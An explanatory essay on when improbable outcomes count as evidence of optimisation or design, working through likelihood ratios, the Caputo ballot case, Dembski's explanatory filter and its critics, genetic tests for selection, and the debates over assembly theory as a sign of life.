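For a shift of d standard deviations, the ratio at height z is roughly e^(dz − d²/2), and somewhat more in the tail. The ratio therefore keeps growing as cases get rarer.

Among 100,000 ordinary people, about three should be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. If a group of that size contains 23, the probability of so many by chance is less than one in a trillion. Chance would not explain this even if someone had searched thousands of groups for the strangest one. But a group of the same size whose mean is half a standard deviation higher should contain about 23 such people, and its typical member is unremarkable, because 31% of ordinary people score above that group's average. If the two groups were combined, the shifted one would supply 88%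 of the people more than 4 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, but only 58% of those above the mean itself.

The shift we should infer depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. If scores followed an exponential distribution, raising everyone's score by half a standard deviation would make cases only about 1.6 times as common, however high the threshold. A sevenfold excess would then require a shift of about two standard deviations.

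How the group formed also matters. Shifting the bell curve by half a standard deviation gives a KL divergence of only 0.18 bits, so a slightly better school or diet for everyone might produce it. A filter that picked members from the ordinary population would have to be much stricter, rejecting at least 86% of candidates to get 7.3 times as many people beyond 4 standard deviations. That takes about 2.9 bits of selection.

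## When an improbable outcome is evidence of optimisation

Nicholas Caputo, an election official in New Jersey, had to decide which party to list first on the ballot, a position that wins extra votes. He claimed that he drew lots, with an equal chance for both parties. His own party, the Democrats, came first in 40 of 41 elections. With fair draws, a record at least this favourable to them has a probability of 42/2^41, or about one in 52 billion (35.6 bits). There have never been enough election officials to make it likely that even one would get such a record by luck.

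To conclude that somebody arranged an outcome like this, one needs three premises. The outcome must be rare if nobody arranged it and likelier if somebody did, and it must not be too improbable beforehand that somebody would. One formula combines them:

odds after = odds before × P(outcome if optimised) / P(outcome if not)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits of evidence for an optimiser. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober use the same comparison in *How Not to Detect Design* to explain why Caputo's record points to cheating. If a cheat would put his own party first 95% of the time, his chance of getting exactly 40 out of 41 is about 26%, compared with one in 54 billion for fair draws. The likelihood ratio is about 14 billion, or 33.7 bits. If one official in 1,000 cheats, the odds that Caputo did are 14 million to one.

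The third premise matters once there is another explanation. Fitelson and colleagues mention the possibility that Caputo innocently spun a roulette wheel on which only 00 stood for the Republicans. An American wheel, with 38 pockets, would give exactly 40 Democrats 37% of the time, so it fits the record even better than cheating. People dismiss the wheel because hardly anyone would choose a party that way in good faith. If it was 1,000 times less plausible than cheating before anyone saw the record, it is still about 700 times less plausible afterwards. The 35.6 bits rule out fair draws but don't help to choose between the wheel and cheating.

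### When a rare result counts against an optimiser

Optimisation power measures only the first premise, and a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that this can mislead. If we know that any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits proves that no optimiser was at work, even though chance does that well only one time in 1,024. The commenter compared the mistake to a common misuse of p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, while a likelihood ratio uses the probability of the observed result itself.

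A student suspected of stealing the answer key to a multiple-choice exam gets 45 of 100 questions right, with four options for each. Someone who guessed would do this well only about one time in 90,000, so the student probably knew something. But a student with the key would almost certainly have scored higher, so the result is strong evidence against the theft.

The strength of evidence from a given score therefore depends on what optimisers usually achieve. Suppose their results are spread evenly between 0 and 100 bits. A result between 10 and 11 bits then has a probability of 1/100 with an optimiser and 1/2,048 without one, which gives 4.4 bits of evidence for an optimiser rather than 10. Results below 6 bits are evidence against an optimiser, because chance produces them more often than an optimiser does. If optimisers instead scored between 10 and 11 bits only once in 100,000 attempts,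 a result in that range would give 5.6 bits of evidence against one.

### Paying for the goal

Caputo's motive was obvious, but often nobody knows what a supposed optimiser wanted. Yudkowsky asks how we could rule out that some mind intended a particular random-looking series of 30 coin tosses. Measured against that goal, the series is perfect and scores 30 bits, but any other series would also score 30 bits against a goal chosen to match it.

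The remedy is to subtract the number of bits it takes to state the goal from the improbability of the outcome, also measured in bits. Any particular series of 30 fair coin tosses has an improbability of 30 bits. An arbitrary series also takes about 30 bits to specify, so nothing is left after the subtraction. If "all heads" takes 8 bits to state, a series of 30 heads leaves 22 bits.

A short calculation shows that this subtraction is enough. Suppose people agree beforehand on a code for stating goals in which no statement is the beginning of another. If L is the length of a goal's statement in bits, the quantities 2^(−L) for all goals then add up to at most 1. For any single goal, chance scores k + L bits or more with a probability of at most 2^(−(k + L)). Adding up these limits for all goals gives

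P(chance meets some goal with k bits to spare) ≤ 2^(−k)

Someone who searches through every possible goal and finds one with 22 bits to spare has therefore seen something that chance produces at most once in four million times. This holds only if they chose the code before seeing the series, because anyone can make a series look intended by inventing a word for it afterwards.

### Strings with short descriptions

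If the goal picks out a single string, the same reasoning limits how many strings can be compressed. Fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a description shorter than n − c bits. We can prove this by counting descriptions. There is one of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so there are 2^(n−c) − 1 descriptions shorter than n − c bits. Each describes at most one of the 2^n strings. For example, among series of 100 coin tosses, fewer than one in 2^60 has a description shorter than 40 bits.

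Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's “complex specified information”*, apply a version of this theorem to Caputo. They assume for the sake of argument that his record has a description of at most 10 bits. Fair draws would produce a record this compressible at most about one time in a billion. No method can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but the length of any known description is an upper limit on it.

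Descriptions can reveal patterns that ordinary tests of randomness miss. Dembski (2005), in *Specification*, describes a classroom trick in which half the students toss a coin 100 times and the other half make up a series. The professor can usually tell them apart, because real tosses tend to contain six or seven identical results in a row and people rarely write that many. Dembski then gives a series that passes this test, with about as many heads as tails, about 50 changes between them and seven tails in a row. But it consists of the binary numbers in order, first those with one digit (0, 1), then those with two (00, 01, 10, 11), and so on. Once someone notices this, chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

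However, an outcome can have a short description without coming from a goal. Elsberry and Shallit think that compressibility detects the output of simple computational processes, many of which occur in nature. They point out that a record like Caputo's, with 40 identical entries and one exception, could also show which days had a large earthquake in California.

### Goal or mechanism

Yudkowsky uses description length to decide when something is worth treating as an optimiser. Describing its goals and how powerful it is takes bits, and should shorten the description of what happens by more bits than that.

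Suppose someone repeatedly releases an animal into a maze with eight exits, moving some of the walls before each release, and it always leaves by the fifth exit. Without an explanation, each result takes 3 bits to record. If it takes 10 bits to introduce the idea that the animal is looking for a particular exit, and 3 more to say which, the explanation takes 13 bits. Four trials would save only 12 bits, but five save 15 and ten save 30. Yudkowsky calls the surplus an "epistemic profit". In practice, we would also need some of the evidence to estimate how reliably the animal finds its exit.

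A simpler mechanical explanation can make it unnecessary to assume a goal. If a coin always lands heads, Yudkowsky sees no reason to add that it wants to. In the maze, the floor might slope towards the fifth exit, in which case a ball would end up there too. The experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by blocking the downhill route. A ball would get stuck behind the barrier, while an animal that wants to reach the exit would go uphill to get round it.

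Yudkowsky therefore thinks talking about optimisation is most useful when we can't predict a system's next steps in detail but can still predict where it will end up, even if we disturb it. How useful it is depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human beings from the workings of their brains without needing to mention their goals.

### Dembski's filter

William Dembski, a mathematician and an advocate of intelligent design, developed this kind of reasoning into a procedure for detecting designers. Fitelson and colleagues describe the version in his 1998 book, which he called the explanatory filter. It considers three explanations in turn:

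1. If the event has a high probability, attribute it to a regularity of nature.
2. If its probability is lower, attribute it to chance, unless the probability is very small and the event is also "specified", meaning that it fits a suitable independent pattern.
3. If both regularity and chance fail, accept design.

Dembski called the combination of small probability and an independent pattern "specified complexity". According to Counterbalance, "complexity" here means improbability, and the threshold is a "universal probability bound" of 10^(−150), or 498 bits. Dembski based the bound on physical limits of the observable universe, arguing that chance processes across the whole universe and its entire history would not have hit a specified target this small.

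In the 2005 essay he made the cost of describing the pattern explicit. Written in bits, his formula is

specified complexity = log₂(1/P) − log₂ φ − 399

P is the probability of the pattern by chance, and φ is the number of patterns that are at least as easy to describe as this one. The 399 bits allow for up to 10^120 tries, the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many bit operations the observable universe could have performed. If the result is greater than 1, Dembski rejects chance.

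Poker shows why Dembski subtracts log₂ φ. A royal flush has a surprisal of 19.3 bits, because four of the 2,598,960 possible hands qualify. "Four aces and the king of diamonds" describes only one hand, so its surprisal is 21.3 bits. The royal flush is still more suspicious, because far fewer patterns are as easy to describe and Dembski therefore subtracts less. If a player had named the second hand before the deal, Dembski would subtract nothing for its description, and that hand would be the more remarkable one.

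His main biological example is the flagellum, the rotating filament that some bacteria use to swim, which he describes as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". A vocabulary of 100,000 basic concepts allows about 10^20 descriptions of up to four concepts, so he subtracts 66 bits. The flagellum would therefore count as designed if its chance probability were below one in 2 × 10^140, or 466 bits. Dembski said that this probability must take Darwinian evolution into account and that nobody had yet calculated it precisely, but he thought early estimates pointed towards design.

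Later, Dembski and two colleagues defined "algorithmic specified complexity", which *Order, Organization, and Randomness* describes as a mathematical hybrid. It is the surprisal of an outcome minus the length of its shortest description. By the same reasoning as for goals, an outcome of the assumed chance process has a probability of at most 2^(−k) of scoring at least k bits. The measure is therefore a sound test of that process, but a high score does not rule out other processes.

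### Which chance hypothesis?

The strongest objection to Dembski's treatment of the flagellum is that the probability he estimated was not the probability of its evolving. Elsberry and Shallit examine the calculation in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. It multiplies the chance that the right proteins arise by the chance that they come together in one place and the chance that they then fit. For the second step, Dembski treated the bacterium as a well-mixed bag of 4,289 kinds of protein. The flagellum needs 250 protein molecules, and he allowed 500 of the kinds to count as suitable. This gives

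(500/4,289)^250 ≈ 4 × 10^(−234)

or about 775 bits. The figure is very sensitive to guesswork. The 500 comes from assuming that each of 50 proteins has 10 acceptable substitutes, and with 11 the result is about 20 billion times as probable. With 22 it no longer falls below Dembski's own bound.

The calculation would fail even with more accurate numbers, because it assumes that a flagellum formed when loose proteins happened to meet, which no biologist thinks. Bacteria build the flagellum from inherited genes, and those genes could have changed gradually under cumulative selection, which can reach targets that a single random draw never would. Elsberry and Shallit cite proposed sequences of intermediate steps and admit that these are less detailed than one might like.

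Dembski left such sequences out because he relied on Michael Behe's claim that the flagellum is "irreducibly complex", meaning that it stops working if any part is missing. On this view, selection would have nothing to favour until all the parts were present. If that were true of every possible route, selection would be of little help, but the argument would then rest on a biological claim about intermediate forms, which the 775 bits are not evidence for. Elsberry and Shallit report that researchers kept finding related proteins in other organisms, and found that some parts of the flagellum were not essential.

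They also show how much the choice of chance hypothesis matters for another of Dembski's examples, a 1,000-digit signal based on the film *Contact*. The signal represents each prime from 2 to 89 by that many 1s, with a 0 after each group and extra 1s at the end.

| How the signal might arise without a designer | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|
| Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 1,000 |
| Random digits, with 1s as common as in the signal (97.7%) | 158 |
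| 24 random choices from the primes below 100 | 111 |

Only the first figure exceeds 498 bits. The third process already involves prime numbers, so appealing to it may seem to assume what needs explaining. Elsberry and Shallit reply that primes also appear in simple models of predators and prey. Most people would still attribute such a signal to intelligence, because they think a natural source of primes is less likely than a civilisation that would broadcast them.

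### Elimination or comparison?

Fitelson and colleagues object that the filter calculates how probable the evidence is by chance but not how probable it is by design. The filter is also supposed to eliminate every possible chance explanation, including those nobody has thought of. *Critical Notice*, a review of a later book by Sober, attributes to him the general principle that a theory can be tested only against rival theories.

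In a reply on Metanexus, Dembski defended elimination as an extension of the statistician Ronald Fisher's significance tests. These tests reject a chance hypothesis when the result falls in a sufficiently improbable region, without requiring an alternative hypothesis. They can be useful. For example, Fisher noticed that Gregor Mendel's results with peas matched Mendel's theory too closely, and Dembski puts the probability of such a close match at about one in 100,000. That was a good reason to look for an explanation, but Fisher's explanation, that an assistant had adjusted the data, is convincing because such an assistant would produce this kind of close match.

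Dembski also argues that comparison implicitly relies on his own method. Every series of 41 fair draws is equally improbable, so he thinks Caputo's record looks suspicious only when one considers the whole group of series with at least 40 Democrats. But we can calculate the likelihood ratio from the exact series alone. A cheat who favours his party 95% of the time would produce that series with probability 0.95^40 × 0.05, or 0.6%, while fair draws would produce it with probability 1/2^41. The ratio is again about 14 billion. Counting all 41 places where the single Republican could appear multiplies both probabilities by 41 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

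His better objection is that nobody knows how to assign probabilities to the actions of an unknown designer. This is a real difficulty, but it weakens the case for design rather than the case for comparing hypotheses. If we have no idea what a designer would make, we have no grounds for saying that a flagellum is more likely with a designer than without one.

Dembski answers that archaeologists recognise tools without knowing their purpose. He also imagines aliens who arrive with the technology to build organisms and with evidence that they were on Earth at key moments in the history of life. If their arrival would make design the better explanation, he asks why it isn't the better explanation already, since the facts of biology are the same. By the formula for the odds, their arrival matters because it changes the other two premises. Learning that a suspect had a key to the house and was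 in town makes a burglary charge more credible, even though the crime scene hasn't changed. Archaeologists likewise already know that people lived in the area and shaped stones.

In 1967, Jocelyn Bell discovered a radio source that pulsed every 1.337 seconds. In half an hour it produced about 1,340 regular pulses, which would be extremely improbable if each had come at a random time. Her team half-jokingly named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". They then found similar signals from other parts of the sky, and several unconnected civilisations seemed much less plausible than one. The sources turned out to be spinning neutron stars. Elsberry and Shallit point out that the astronomers considered natural and artificial explanations side by side. A filter that accepted design once the known natural explanations had failed would have given the wrong answer.

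### Tests for selection on genes

Geneticists can test for selection more reliably because they have a model of what happens without it. Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most genetic differences between species spread by chance, because they did not affect survival. In a population with M copies of a gene, each of which mutates with probability u per generation, Mu new mutations arise in each generation. Without selection, each new mutation has a 1/M chance of eventually replacing all the other versions. Multiplying the two gives u replacements per generation, whatever the population's size.

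In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman used this theory to test a gene that helps fruit flies break down alcohol. Some changes in DNA alter the protein a gene encodes, while "silent" ones do not. If both kinds spread only by chance, the ratio of one kind to the other should be the same for differences within a species as for differences between species.

| | Silent | Protein-changing |
|---|---|---|
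| Variation within species | 42 | 2 |
| Fixed differences between species | 17 | 7 |

At the ratio in the first row, 17 silent differences between species should come with about 0.8 protein-changing ones, but there were seven. If the nine protein-changing differences were distributed at random among the 68 positions, seven or more would fall in the second row about once in 136 times, which is 7.1 bits. Selection makes this pattern more likely because a useful mutation spreads through a species quickly, so it spends little time as variation within the species and then remains as a difference from other species.

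Seven bits is enough for one gene chosen in advance, but in a test of 20,000 genes, about 150 would reach seven bits by luck. The baseline can also be wrong. If the species once had much smaller populations, slightly harmful mutations could have spread by chance then, producing the same excess without any useful mutation. A change in population size affects the whole genome, while selection for a useful mutation acts mainly on one region. Geneticists therefore often compare a gene with the rest of the genome, so that the baseline includes the effects of population history.

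### Is the genetic code better than chance?

Biologists can also ask whether a system does its job better than random alternatives would. In the genetic code, groups of three DNA letters stand for amino acids, the components of proteins. If a cell misreads one letter, the resulting amino acid often has similar chemical properties to the correct one, which limits the damage. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the real code with a million random alternatives. Three-letter groups that share an amino acid in the real code still shared one in each alternative, but the amino acids were shuffled. When Freeland and Hurst weighted errors by their likely frequency, only one alternative limited the damage better than the real code.

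This is an optimisation power of about 20 bits, but here too we have to correct for the choice of goal. If there were 100 equally reasonable ways to score a code, we would subtract 6.6 bits for finding one on which the real code excels. The remaining 13 or so bits would still be hard to attribute to luck.

The result does not mean that the code is the best possible one. There are 2.4 × 10^18 ways to shuffle 20 amino acids, or 61 bits' worth, so if one in a million is better than the real code, more than two trillion are. The result also does not prove that selection against errors shaped the code. In one alternative explanation, the code began with fewer amino acids, and new ones took over some of the letter groups of chemically related older ones. Similar amino acids would then have similar letter groups even without selection against errors. Separating the two explanations requires comparing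 the real code with codes that grew in this way rather than with shuffled ones.

### Assembly theory

Molecules from another planet may have no genes to compare and no known function. Assembly theory is an attempt to recognise selection from the molecules themselves. According to *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025), an object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from given building blocks, when anything already built can be reused. A chain of 16 identical letters has an index of 4, because joining the chain to a copy of itself at each step gives lengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16, while a chain of 16 different letters has an index of 15. For molecules, the building blocks are chemical bonds.

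The theory combines this index with the number of copies. One complicated molecule could be a fluke, but *Assembly Spaces* (2026) argues that large numbers of identical complicated molecules are strong evidence of selection. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) describes an equation that measures the selection behind a collection of objects. Its result grows exponentially with the index but only in proportion to the number of copies, so one more step counts as much as 2.7 times as many copies. The result is a score rather than a likelihood ratio, because it does not include the probability that chemistry without life would produce the molecules.

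In 2021 Leroy Cronin, Sara Walker and colleagues looked for a threshold by experiment. They broke molecules apart in a mass spectrometer and used the number of different fragments to estimate the assembly index, after checking the method on molecules whose index they could calculate. They then tested samples that included bacteria, yeast, minerals and material from the Murchison meteorite. Only samples from living things, or made by them, scored above about 15.

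We can infer little from a score below the threshold. *Metrology of Complexity* gives an index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, two amino acids that all known life uses. A high score is meant to be decisive, but a few samples can't establish that. Even if 30 non-living sources all scored below 15, up to about one in ten non-living sources could still score above 15, at 95% confidence. The case for a sharp threshold therefore depends on the theoretical argument that undirected chemistry has too many possible products to make many copies of any one complicated molecule.

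### Minerals and compression

In 2024 Robert Hazen and colleagues challenged the threshold with clusters of atoms that form in water without the help of living things and become part of mineral crystals. They calculated indices of up to 21 for clusters in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite. *Metrology of Complexity* gives the same value, 21, for ATP, the molecule that carries energy in living cells.

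Supporters can reply that these values were calculated, not measured, and that the threshold applies to covalently bonded molecules. *Assembly Spaces* states that different materials need different construction steps, so a threshold for one need not hold for another. *Metrology of Complexity* treats how to measure selection in minerals as an open problem.

The minerals also show that the word "selection" is ambiguous. *Assembly Spaces* uses it in the broadest sense, for any process that repeatedly and preferentially makes the same thing. Crystal growth does that, so mineral clusters fit the theory in this sense. But they are then a counterexample to the more interesting claim that a high index with many copies is a sign of life.

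Another group of critics denies that the index measures anything new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that counting reusable parts is a form of the compression used in ZIP files, which saves space by referring back to earlier repetitions. Its abstract claims to prove that the theory is equivalent to Shannon entropy, and reports that ordinary compression programs reproduce the theory's results. *Metrology of Complexity* stresses one difference, which is that the assembly index requires no assumptions about the probabilities of different objects.

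The critics reply in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) that they never required the index to compress perfectly. They want evidence that it works better than other compression methods, or that nature favours the particular kind of repetition it counts. They say other methods separate organic from inorganic compounds at least as well.

The mineral objection is a more serious problem than the compression critique for using the index as a test for life. A test can be useful even if an older method works equally well, as long as non-living sources almost never pass it. The compression critique mainly casts doubt on the further claim that the index shows how much selection went into making an object.

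Neither dispute was settled by 2026. *Assembly Spaces* still describes a threshold above which non-living processes do not make objects in large numbers, and presents it as the first molecular sign of life to be predicted by theory and confirmed by measurement. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) connects the theory with a classic problem in compression, finding the shortest set of rules that generates a given string. *Searching for Life-As-We-Don't-Know-It* (2026) proposes adapting the theory to the atmospheres of distant planets. It notes that researchers are finding new non-living sources of the usual signs of life faster than they are finding new signs. Each of those sources makes the evidence more probable without life, and so lowers the likelihood ratio for a gas that once looked convincing.
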